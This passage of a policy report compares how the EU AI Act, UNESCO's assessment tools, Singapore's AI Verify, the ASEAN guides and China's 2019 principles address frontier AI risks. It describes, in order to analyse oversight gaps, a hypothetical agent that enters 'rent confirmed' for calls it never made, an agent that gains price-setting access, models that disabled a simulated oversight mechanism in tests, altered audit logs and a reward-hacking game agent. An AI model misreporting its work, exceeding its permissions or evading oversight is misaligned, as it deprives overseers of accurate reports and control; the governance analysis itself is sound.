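- **Scoring of citizens.** Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
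- **Face recognition.** Article 5 bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing people. It also bans building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
- **AI in disguise.** The Act does not generally ban AI systems that people might mistake for humans, but Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
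- **Autonomous weapons.** The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

In 2021, two years after the expert group removed the red lines, the Commission proposed narrower bans on social scoring and real-time biometric identification. Lawmakers have since added to Article 5 again, and the further prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. The 2019 deletion may have lost Metzinger's side an argument, but it did not stop lawmakers from legislating on the same topics.

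The member states' continuing responsibility for national security explains the gap on weapons more simply than the wording of the guidelines does. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh suspected that the arms industry had kept the subject out of the 2020 White Paper. They offered no evidence, but they had some reason to find the omission odd, because the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an international ban.

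The long-term risks returned in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, not as a prohibition or a heading in the high-risk rules. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter while negotiating the Act. The 2019 footnote therefore did not stop lawmakers from addressing severe risks, although it may not have helped them either.

Societal and environmental wellbeing had the opposite history from the topic that lost its red line but still entered the Act. It was one of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, and Recital 27 still lists it, but no article in the high-risk requirements covers it. The Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct. JTC 21 has published a report on sustainable AI, but the subject was not among the ten topics in the Commission's request.

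#### Product safety law

Product safety law explains this pattern better. Since 1985 the EU has written "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The method suits a harm that a provider can link to one product and its intended purpose, such as a hiring system that rates women lower than men, but not the combined effect of many products on society or a tendency that persists across a model's different uses.

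If the expert group had kept its whole section on long-term risks, Recital 27 might mention eight topics, but Article 9 would probably still focus on each system's intended purpose, because the Commission took that approach from product law, not from the guidelines. The Commission's request would still concern high-risk systems, and JTC 21 would have as much difficulty finding a test. A committee member proposing rules against concealment could perhaps have cited the section, but it would have helped only modestly, because Article 14 already supports such rules and has legal force.

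#### The make-up of the committee

Companies have a strong position in the standards bodies too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the members of the national AI standards committee in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission (2025) replied that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, and that consumers, workers and civil society had clearly more representatives there than in standards work for other safety rules. Both statements can be true, because civil society has usually had very few seats.

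The number of seats also understates the difference in resources. Gornet found that JTC 21 experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. A team can follow several drafts at once, but a volunteer may have to choose between the meetings on bias and human oversight.

This imbalance could well affect how demanding the standards are. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A firm could follow every required step and still sell a biased system. Many companies prefer process standards because they leave room for different products. But the lack of reliable tests also favors such standards. Even a committee without company experts would find it hard to set a maximum rate of concealment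 when nobody knows how to measure it.

The committee's make-up is a weaker explanation for why the list of requested standards omits frontier risks, because the Commission wrote that list after discussing it with the standards bodies, civil society organisations and the member states. JTC 21 still has choices within the list, and could treat an agent's concealment as a problem of human oversight, traceability or risk management.

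Outsiders cannot easily find out whether anyone on JTC 21 has proposed logs that an agent cannot alter. The committee does not publish its agendas or minutes, and the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the lack of public access in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that on 27 November she had asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. If the minutes become public, they could show whether a member asked for such logs and the committee rejected the idea, or whether nobody raised it.

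## UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and its assessment tools

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, chose not to fix a definition of AI. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, explains that any single definition would have to change as the technology developed. The OECD had to revise its own definition two years later. If fixed definitions keep frontier risks out of later work, UNESCO's text should have adapted more easily. The two assessment tools that UNESCO has since built on the Recommendation provide a way to check whether it did.

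### A description instead of a definition

The Recommendation describes AI systems as processing data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. They operate with varying degrees of autonomy and lead to outcomes "such as prediction and decision-making". A strict reader could fairly call this a definition, but it is looser than the OECD's 2019 text because its lists are open-ended and it doesn't mention whose objectives a system pursues. It therefore clearly covers a model with a goal that nobody gave it.

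The Recommendation is also narrower because it covers ethical issues only as far as they fall within UNESCO's mandate, and it focuses particularly on education, science, culture and communication. Its one remark about the long term is that AI could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", which concerns how people see themselves rather than whether they can switch off an AI system.

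### Control, responsibility and testing

Under the principle of proportionality, anyone who chooses AI should be able to justify the choice. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a rigorous scientific basis. A city that could plan its rubbish collection with a spreadsheet would struggle to justify using a large model with access to residents' records. UNESCO adds that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU's expert group had removed limits of this kind in 2019, though UNESCO's text is voluntary.

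Under the Recommendation, "final human determination should apply" to decisions that could be irreversible or a matter of life and death. This could help with loss of control, which may be irreversible. But the rule covers decisions that people already understand to be irreversible. It would not apply if an agent deleted the only backup during a routine clean-up and nobody had identified that decision as irreversible.

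The principle of human oversight allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as they make that decision themselves. "As a rule", they should not cede life-and-death decisions. This qualifier leaves room for exceptions, perhaps for an automatic emergency brake, and fits awkwardly with the firmer wording on proportionality. A larger problem is that the passage treats control as something people hand over knowingly, when in a loss of control they may never have agreed to hand it over.

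UNESCO also asks states not to give AI systems legal personality, so that ultimate responsibility always lies with a person or an organisation. This rule would help a court decide whom to hold liable, but it would not help an engineer stop an agent. It might still help indirectly, since a company that has to pay for the damage has a reason to keep its systems under control.

The Recommendation is most specific about standards. It calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that others can judge compliance objectively. It also calls on developers to test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if necessary, and suggests certification schemes with regular monitoring. A committee that wanted a test for deception could have cited any of these passages.

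### The two tools

The Recommendation called for both tools, and UNESCO launched them in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO developed them because, it argues, nobody can codify every aspect of AI without stifling innovation, and harm may occur at any stage of a system's life. Its reason for not defining AI is similar.

The first tool, UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, assesses countries on five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. Each contains questions and indicators, some of them numerical. UNESCO (2025) reports that 17% of people in rural Kenya had internet connections, compared with 44% in urban areas, and that Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. In Chile, ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and sharing. Governments need to know such things before they can use or regulate AI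 well, but a country could close all these gaps and still have nobody able to test a frontier model.

The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is for assessing individual projects. UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, although developers can use it too. The project team first describes the system, explains why the project needs AI, and checks the plan against the Recommendation's limits on use. Then, for each principle, the team answers questions about its safeguards and lists possible benefits and harms.

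The team rates each harm by its scale, its scope, its likelihood and how far people could repair the damage. The top rating for scale, "catastrophic", covers loss of life, irreversible injury and harm to the biosphere. The team must also describe the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. The team could easily include loss of control in these tables, but only if someone thought of it. The scoring guidance sets no rating at which a team must abandon a project.

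### What the questions would reveal

These are the questions most likely to expose a model that deceives people or resists correction.

| Subject | What UNESCO asks the project team | What a truthful answer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | How would you know if someone had poisoned the data or manipulated the system? | A model that misleads people without outside interference |
| Testing | Have you tested the system before use, and again since? | A model that behaves differently in tests |
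| Change after release | Does the model acquire abilities from data in the field? | A tendency that the model acquired in training |
| Override | Can a person override the system's decisions, and who may do so? | An override that fails, or that nobody sees a reason to use |
| Expertise | Can the system make decisions that the people in charge lack the competence to criticise, modify or override? | Resistance from a system that its operators understand well |
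| Records | Is there an audit trail of all the system's decisions? | False entries, if the system writes the trail itself |
| Human autonomy | Could people come to rely on the system too much? | Deception of people who use it cautiously |

None of these questions is directly about deception by the model. Suppose a city buys an agent to process housing benefit claims, and the agent has to confirm each claimant's rent with the landlord. Some landlords are slow to reply, so the agent stops contacting them and enters "rent confirmed". The city tested the agent on landlords who replied at once. A supervisor can override any payment, and the system keeps a full audit trail. The city could answer all of UNESCO's questions truthfully without knowing that the agent was recording confirmations it never received.

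UNESCO also asks whether the team has a procedure for investigating claims from the public, researchers or the media. A landlord's report that nobody had called might expose the agent, but an overpaid claimant has little reason to complain.

The question about overrides is closer to the problem of systems resisting correction, but a team can answer yes just because there is an override button on the screen. A more useful question would be when someone last stopped the system mid-task, and what happened. UNESCO asks how quickly a team can revoke people's access to the system, including their power to override it, but does not ask there how quickly the team can revoke the system's own permissions.

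The question about expertise is the best of the set. If the city's staff can't follow what an agent is doing well enough to correct it, they have to say so, whatever the agent's aims are. Their answer could reveal that the office is gradually losing control even though the off-switch still works.

UNESCO's treatment of agency might discourage teams from looking for deception. UNESCO describes the idea that AI systems have agency as a common misconception, which a system may reinforce with phrases such as "I think". The warning is sensible for a shopping assistant that seems to have feelings. But a false report misleads its reader whether or not the model has intentions, and an official who reads the warning might conclude that only people can mislead, and never check whether a model misreports its work. UNESCO could have kept the warning and added a question about false reports.

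Another weakness is that the buyer often can't answer the questions. UNESCO acknowledges this and suggests sending some of them to bidders. But a supplier competing for a contract has an interest in giving reassuring answers, and if it built its product on another company's model, it may not know the answers either. UNESCO does ask teams to list the outside models they depend on and the risks of each. Its example is a pre-trained model that reproduces bias, but a careful team could also list deception.

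### Use by governments and standards bodies

According to UNESCO, over 70 countries were carrying out the readiness assessment by November 2025. India has since launched its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), and Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026).

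Outside funding explains much of this spread. Projects funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, those funded by Japan cover 24, and one funded by the European Commission covers 18, which makes 57 if no country appears twice. So the large total is weak evidence that governments found UNESCO's wording especially adaptable.

Fewer countries seem to have used the Ethical Impact Assessment. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes how UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a Chilean university laboratory, piloted it with public and private institutions across Latin America. The Commission's project is meant to pilot both tools in its 18 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many assessments have been completed.

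The closest known link to binding rules is a project listed in *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a catalogue from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The project was planned for 2024 and 2025 and was to examine how tools such as the Ethical Impact Assessment could help the authorities that supervise AI. Such help would still fall short of a legal duty to carry out the assessment. No technical standard is known to take its requirements from either UNESCO tool, although a national purchasing rule that does so could easily go unnoticed abroad. NIST, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC all took their definitions of AI from other texts.

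UNESCO itself borrowed heavily from other organisations. It declined to define AI, but the form on which a team describes its system follows an OECD classification scheme. The severity tables come from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, and the approach to scoring comes from UN principles on business and human rights.

In September 2026, UNESCO held its fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, where putting the Recommendation into practice was still on the agenda. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, said governance was struggling to keep pace with AI.

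### Whether the missing definition helped

The 2023 assessment gives some support to the prediction that a text without a fixed definition adapts more easily. It includes a question about whether a project builds on a model such as ChatGPT, and a warning about attackers who hide instructions in documents or websites that a chatbot reads. UNESCO added both without having to amend the Recommendation.

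The prediction is much less accurate for frontier risks. NIST's framework and President Biden's executive order each had a fixed definition of AI but still covered some of these risks. UNESCO had no fixed definition, yet its questions about safety and oversight leave out deception by models.

UNESCO's safety principle may have influenced the tool more than its approach to definition did. UNESCO begins the principle broadly, with "unwanted harms", but then states that better access to data, with protection for privacy, will make AI safe and secure. It quotes the principle at the start of the tool's safety questions, and four of the six main questions are about tampering with the system or its data. This wording may have led the drafters to focus on data security. But they were also writing for purchasing officials, who deal with data breaches far more often than with deceptive models and who,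 in 2023, had few tests for deception to request from suppliers.

The Recommendation may also have avoided constraining anyone because so few standards depended on it. It could lock in a view of AI only if others adopted that view, and no auditor's checklist or product certificate is known to rely on UNESCO's description of AI. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the first, but the two are hard to separate because the missing definition may itself have discouraged drafters from using the Recommendation. Legislators have to specify which systems a law covers, and the OECD's one-sentence definition was easier to copy than UNESCO's description, which fills most of a page and comes with a reason not to write a definition. UNESCO's mandate probably also limited adoption, since engineers looking for safety requirements would not naturally start with an organisation for education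 and culture.

A proper test would need a text that has no fixed definition of AI but that many standards relied on. The Ethical Impact Assessment could still become such a text if supervisors began to require it. They would then have to decide which systems needed an assessment, and would probably write or borrow a definition of AI.

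## Singapore's testing framework and the ASEAN guides

UNESCO gives governments questions to answer about their AI systems, while Singapore has also given companies software that tests some systems directly. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles, and a second edition a year later, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024). It then developed a testing toolkit called AI Verify and led the drafting of two guides for ASEAN. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy, was involved in all of this work, so comparing the texts helps show what changed when the nine other governments then in ASEAN had to agree.

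IMDA wrote the Model Framework for companies. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) describes it as a way to turn ethics principles into measures organisations can carry out. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission also worked with the World Economic Forum on a self-assessment guide for companies to compare their practices with the framework. Such a guide depends on what a company knows and is willing to write down about itself. In May 2022 the two agencies launched AI Verify, which adds tests of the AI model.

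### What AI Verify tests and what it asks

AI Verify covers eleven principles, including safety, security, accountability, and human agency and oversight. Its original software tests only three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023). IMDA set up the foundation in 2023 to develop the toolkit with companies and outside programmers.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. It uploads the model as a file, and the toolkit tests the model's answers but not its internal workings. The AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* calls these black-box tests. A fairness test might compare how often the model wrongly rejects women and men. An explainability test estimates how much each factor, such as income or age, contributed to the answers. A robustness test checks whether the model still works on unexpected input.

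According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, AI Verify sets no ethical thresholds and gives no pass or fail marks, so it doesn't determine whether the bank's model is fair enough. In 2023 it also worked only with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories or predict a number. That includes a loan model but not a chatbot or an agent that plans its own work.

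The other part of AI Verify is a checklist covering all eleven principles. Each item in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence a company should hold. The company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation. An interactive version on the foundation's website has 106 checks, including 17 on safety, nine on human agency and oversight, and one on explainability.

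Some of these checks could help expose a model that misreports its work. Under one, companies should log all of a model's inputs and outputs and keep the logs long enough for someone to review. Where a person has to approve the model's recommendations, companies should also log whether the person accepted or rejected them. A reviewer could then compare an agent's report with what it did, as long as the agent couldn't alter the log.

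In another check, the company runs the model several times on the same input to see whether the answers stay within limits the system's owner accepts. This would catch an erratic model, but not one that gave the same false report every time.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the checklist expanded to cover generative AI in May 2025. Companies can run technical tests on language models with Project Moonshot, a separate open-source toolkit that IMDA and its partners built in 2024. Moonshot runs benchmarks and automates red-teaming, using algorithms and other language models to write hostile prompts. TechNode Global reports that Singapore also has a Starter Kit with guidance on testing generative AI applications, and that businesses can run these tests on Moonshot.

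Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), published by the AI Verify Foundation, concedes that benchmarks and red-teaming fall far short of a robust assessment of safety. It also notes a shortage of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the initial evaluations it recommends cover robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic content and data governance. At least on this account, the limits of testing methods were a greater constraint than the wording of the eleven principles.

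One of those principles, human agency and oversight, seems to have moved closer to concerns about loss of control. In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum summarised it as designing systems so that they do not diminish people's ability to make decisions. The AI Verify Foundation now describes it as the ability to apply "appropriate oversight and control measures". The focus has shifted from mainly protecting people's autonomy to controlling the system, under a heading that was evidently broad enough to cover both.

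### The crosswalks to NIST and ISO

A company that has completed the AI Verify checklist can reuse much of its evidence elsewhere. NIST (2023) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and its own risk management framework that October. The two agencies had started working together in 2022, while NIST was still holding public workgroups on its framework. The similarity between the two texts may therefore come partly from this cooperation and partly from older principles that both agencies knew.

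The crosswalk matches AI Verify's process checks to the outcomes in NIST's framework. One check can appear several times, as with an accountability check that counts towards two NIST governance categories. The crosswalk leaves out the technical tests because NIST has no testing toolkit to match them to. A bank can therefore use the crosswalk to show an American customer that its procedures cover a NIST outcome, but not to convert its fairness test results into a NIST score.

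The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. It pairs ISO's controls on information for users with AI Verify's transparency checks, and ISO's impact assessments with checks on safety and on societal and environmental wellbeing. It matches ISO's controls on an organisation's AI policy only to "organisational considerations", a twelfth group of checks outside the eleven principles.

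That extra group suggests that a list of principles is not very binding. AI Verify's developers needed a place for questions about company management and added one without having to revise the principles. They could presumably add a group on deception or loss of control in the same way if they had checks to put in it.

### The first ASEAN guide

ASEAN's digital ministers launched the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore on 2 February 2024. ASEAN wrote it for organisations that develop or use "traditional AI", meaning systems that mostly classify, recommend or predict. It has seven principles:

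- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

The ASEAN guide cites the OECD, UNESCO and the EU's ethics guidelines, but organises its practical advice under the four headings of Singapore's Model Framework. It also recommends AI Verify as a testing tool. Its definition of AI uses NIST's wording, in which a system works towards "a given set of objectives", rather than the older OECD phrase "human-defined objectives". The OECD phrase therefore can't explain what the guide leaves out.

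The principle of security and safety calls for precautions so that, if a system makes unsafe decisions, people can intervene to prevent harm or the system can safely disengage itself. ASEAN's main example is a self-driving car, whose driver should be able to take over easily. ASEAN published this provision three months before the OECD added its own on overriding AI systems.

#### How much people should be involved

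The guide tells companies to rate a system by the severity and probability of the harm it could cause, and to choose how closely people should control it based on that rating. If the risk is high, the system should only make recommendations, and a person should decide. In other cases, a person can supervise the system and step in when necessary. For low-risk tasks, such as recommending products in an online shop, the system can act without a person being able to override it.

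Choosing a level of oversight based on risk works reasonably well for a system that does one thing, but an agent's level of risk can change during a single job. Suppose a shop lets an agent choose which products to display, and the agent finds that it can also change prices. The shop chose a low level of oversight for recommendations, but never decided that the agent should set prices unsupervised. The guide tells companies to keep reviewing the risks, and its planning questions include which actions an "AI agent" will perform on its own. A careful company could use that question to limit the agent's permissions before it starts.

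The ASEAN guide also warns about people who approve a system's outputs out of habit because it is usually right. This warning is useful for overseeing a deceptive model, although the guide addresses unintended errors. Its discussion of deception, under human-centricity, is about companies that use AI to trick customers, for example with misleading default settings.

#### The risk that ASEAN left out

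At the end of the guide, ASEAN recommends adapting it for generative AI and lists six risks of such AI. The list and some of its sentences closely follow a discussion paper that the guide cites, *Generative AI*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation in June 2023.

| Singapore's six risks, 2023 | ASEAN's six risks, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and "hallucinations" | Mistakes and anthropomorphism |
| Disinformation, toxicity and cyber-threats | Factually inaccurate responses and disinformation; deepfakes, impersonation, fraudulent and malicious activities |
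| Copyright challenges | Infringement of intellectual property rights |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy and confidentiality |
| Embedded biases | Propagation of embedded biases |
| Values, alignment and the difficulty of good instructions | None |

ASEAN split the material on disinformation between two risks and dropped alignment. The Singaporean paper had explained alignment in practical terms, saying that developers often specify a goal badly and the system then pursues it as written. Its example is a game-playing agent that repeatedly crashed itself because this earned extra points. The paper also recommends faster research so that people's ability to control AI keeps up with more powerful models.

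In a separate box, the paper acknowledges experts' warnings about existential risk from very powerful AI, but it concentrates on uses with an immediate effect on trust and safety. It still has a heading for alignment. ASEAN's drafters had the paper, and nothing in the seven principles prevented them from keeping that heading, but they left it out. ASEAN has not explained the omission, which may reflect an effort to limit the list to harms that all its members recognised.

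### Frontier risks in the expanded guide

ASEAN published the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* on 17 January 2025, less than a year after the first guide. ASEAN describes the six inherited risks as "the basis for this paper". The guide then adds a subsection called "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". This subsection covers misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, the controllability of advanced systems, misalignment, and longer-term effects on jobs, privacy and the environment.

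ASEAN notes that experts disagree about whether and when AI could become independent of human control, but it reports "broad consensus" that current technology cannot pose such risks. It treats misalignment as a more distant risk, one that might arise when agentic, self-improving systems work without human oversight and pursue goals that harm people. In its summary, ASEAN also says these highly advanced models are not widespread in the region.

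The claim about consensus was a fair reading of the evidence ASEAN's drafters had. Their sources include the interim *International AI Safety Report* of May 2024, which expressed much the same view. But that report was already eight months old when the guide came out, and new models appear every few months.

#### What has overtaken the consensus

In laboratory tests, models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, so it is now much harder to argue that current systems lack the relevant abilities altogether.

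Testing also provides less reassurance than it once did. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone programming them, and that evaluations are often spot checks that can't reliably rule them out. A finding that current models cannot evade control may therefore be due as much to inadequate tests as to the models' limited abilities.

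Companies now use the kind of agent that ASEAN assigned to the longer term. In January 2026, almost exactly a year after the expanded guide, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that deploy such agents, which suggests that its government didn't see them as a distant prospect. Computer Weekly reports that the guidance deals with risks such as unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

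Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, so no new consensus has replaced the old one. But ASEAN's statement is no longer a good reason to postpone work on control, especially for the more ordinary failures in which an agent takes an unauthorised action and its operator notices too late.

ASEAN's argument that advanced models were not widespread in the region was weak even in 2025, because a user in Jakarta with an ordinary subscription could be misled by the output of a model trained in California.

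### Whether the inherited list held frontier risks back

The expanded guide's organisation gives some support to the view that the focus on the six risks reduced attention to frontier risks. The guide treats the six as present problems with known remedies, and frontier risks as something for policymakers to be aware of. For testing, it recommends regional benchmarks on safety, fairness and performance that reflect local languages and cultures, but not tests of whether people can stop an agent. Its security recommendations do mention "frontier risks", but the examples are phishing and code written by AI.

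The seven principles, however, were easy to extend. ASEAN kept all of them and explained what each means for generative AI. Under accountability, it now notes that systems can produce outcomes their creators did not intend, and recommends "dynamic testing" for unforeseen behaviour. Under security and safety, it discusses red-teaming and training methods that discourage harmful outputs. A regulator could use either passage to justify a test for deception.

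ASEAN also made "safety and alignment research and development" one of nine policy areas, less than a year after omitting alignment from its list of risks. It took all nine headings from Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, whose nine parts have the same names in the same order. Because the heading didn't come from the principles, it isn't good evidence that they adapted well.

Because ASEAN reused Singapore's headings, the two texts show how much drafters can change while the headings stay the same.

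| Subject | Singapore's framework, 2024 | ASEAN's expanded guide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models | Policymakers could define risk thresholds above which extra oversight applies | No thresholds |
| Dangerous abilities | Research should include tests for autonomous replication and long-horizon planning | No such tests |
| Why alignment research is needed | Human control must keep pace with present risks and "future catastrophic risks" | Many effects of these systems are not well understood, and experts still debate how to guarantee behaviour |
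| Main action on research | Accelerate it, with cooperation between safety institutes | Share research across the region, identify priorities and connect safety institutes |

The expanded ASEAN guide, written for ten governments, is consistently milder than Singapore's framework. Singapore chaired the working group that developed the guide, and the group's sources included Singapore's framework, NIST's generative AI profile and the G7 code of conduct. The drafters had examples of stronger language and a suitable heading for it, so a lack of either does not explain the difference.

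A better explanation is that ASEAN needs consensus among ten governments whose countries have very different levels of digital development. The guide devotes several pages to language models for Thai, Vietnamese and other regional languages, which existing models served badly. A government still trying to get a usable chatbot in its national language may reasonably think that others should deal with autonomous replication. ASEAN also limited the recommendations to what it could do as a regional body and left out advice for national policymakers. Forums and shared guidelines fit that scope better than thresholds and mandatory tests.

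Industry had some influence too, though it's hard to say how much. The drafters consulted experts from Accenture, a large technology consultancy, and their source list includes papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta. But Singapore consulted many of the same kinds of companies on its own framework and still mentioned catastrophic risks.

The seven principles permitted coverage of frontier risks, though the list of six risks probably made it easier to treat frontier risks as an appendix. The evidence doesn't show that the list blocked anything. ASEAN added the subsection on frontier risks without amending the earlier guide, and said it was putting these risks off because experts thought current systems couldn't cause them, a reason unrelated to the list. That reason is now much weaker, so the next revision of the guide could settle whether the list was an obstacle. If it was, better evidence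 about the risks would make little difference to how the guide treats them.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore did not wait for a regional revision. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, presents it as building on the Model Framework of 2020. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts:

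- assessing and bounding the risks at the start
- making people meaningfully accountable
- putting technical controls and processes in place
- enabling end users to act responsibly

Bounding the risks at the start is the most relevant to loss of control. An operator who can't be sure what an agent will try to do can still restrict which accounts, files and tools it can use. The shop's agent from the earlier example could not change prices if the company had never given it access to them. This also works against a deceptive model, because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

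Teo was also concerned about lock-in, specifically in products. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore positions itself as early mover on agentic AI governance at Davos*, reports that Teo, the minister, wants to influence how companies design agentic systems before their architectures become entrenched. Once thousands of firms have built their operations around agents with broad permissions, restricting those permissions will be expensive. Early guidance could prevent this, but it could also entrench a poor idea of what agents need, since few firms have much experience with them.

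Singapore covered AI agents in a new document and left its older frameworks in place. A simple explanation is that a company with a loan-scoring model has little use for advice about agents. Lock-in would produce the same pattern, but there is no sign that anyone tried to add agents to the earlier text and failed.

### What ASEAN and its members have done with the guides

The first guide proposed a regional working group on AI governance, and ASEAN set one up in March 2024, chaired by IMDA. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, digital ministers widened the group's mandate in January 2025 to lead and coordinate AI initiatives across ASEAN. It can now create regional standards and develop assessments for particular industries. The group met in Singapore in June and September that year, alongside a seminar with Microsoft and a training programme for policymakers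 with Google. As of September 2025, IMDA listed only the two guides as the group's projects.

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, also promoted a regional network on AI safety. Such a network could carry out the expanded guide's proposals on alignment research.

Singapore has the clearest link between the guides and tests, but the influence ran mostly from the tests to the guides. AI Verify was 20 months old when ASEAN recommended it, and Project Moonshot was already in use when the expanded guide presented it as a model for others. The 2025 AI Verify checklist describes itself as consistent with ASEAN's framework, along with those of the EU, the OECD and the US, but this doesn't show that ASEAN's text prompted any particular check.

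ASEAN could still turn the tools into something closer to a regional standard. The expanded guide suggests that members agree on a list of preferred evaluation methods, so that a company's test results from one country would be accepted in another. If the list covered only tests for bias, toxic content and factual errors, companies would have a good commercial reason to run those tests and much less reason to pay for others. The choice of tests could then constrain later work on frontier risks more than the seven principles have.

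Both guides are voluntary, and the expanded one states that it changes nobody's legal obligations. Vietnam went further on its own and passed a general AI law in December 2025. The law sorts AI systems by risk, but so do both the first ASEAN guide and the EU AI Act, so this resemblance alone doesn't show that Vietnam turned the ASEAN guide into law.

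## China's 2019 governance principles and its later safety standards

The OECD's 2019 principles did not provide for stopping an AI system that misbehaves. Two Chinese texts from May and June of that year called for AI systems to be controllable and for research on the risks of more advanced AI. If early wording helps later drafters cover frontier risks, Chinese drafters should have had an advantage. Chinese standards writers have since warned of AI that copies itself and seizes control from people, but their main national standard for generative AI requires no test for either.

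### The two texts of 2019

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng and colleagues, 2019), which a Beijing research institute released on 25 May. Under the principle "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. The document also encourages research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and "adaptive revisions" of AI principles, policies and regulations as the technology develops. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a June commentary, called the OECD's text bland by comparison but noted that the Beijing principles lacked concrete steps.

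On 17 June an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight national principles. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the ministry had set up the committee in March, and Zeng was one of its seven members. The committee's own English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), differs in places from the independent English text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), so the wording is worth checking against the Chinese original, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019).

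| Chinese | Literal meaning | DigiChina | The committee's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | Safe or secure, and controllable | "Secure/safe and controllable" | "Safety and Controllability" |
| 安全评估和管控能力 | Capacity to assess safety or security, and to manage and control | "security assessment and management capabilities" | "safety assessment and control capacities" |
| 未来更高级人工智能 | More advanced AI of the future | "increasingly advanced AI" | "higher level of AI in the future" |
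| 有利于人类 | Beneficial to humanity | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

The word 安全 means both safety and security, so readers may think of either accidents or hackers. The committee also didn't define controllability or specify who should have control. It listed controllability with transparency, explainability and reliability as qualities that developers should continuously improve, but set no minimum level. Neither 2019 text mentions self-replication or deception by models.

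The eighth national principle, "agile governance", covers future AI. In the committee's English version, governance "should be adaptive and inclusive", but that phrase is not in the Chinese text, which calls for better management mechanisms, a more complete governance system, and continuing research to anticipate the risks of more advanced AI. The Beijing principles committed more clearly to adaptation, because they applied it to the principles themselves.

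"Controllable" also had an older meaning in Chinese technology policy. China's National Security Law of 2015 uses the phrase 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important data. There it refers largely to security of supply and state control, including less dependence on foreign suppliers. An official could therefore support "controllable AI" while thinking mainly about where the chips come from.

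### How frontier risks entered the standards committee's work

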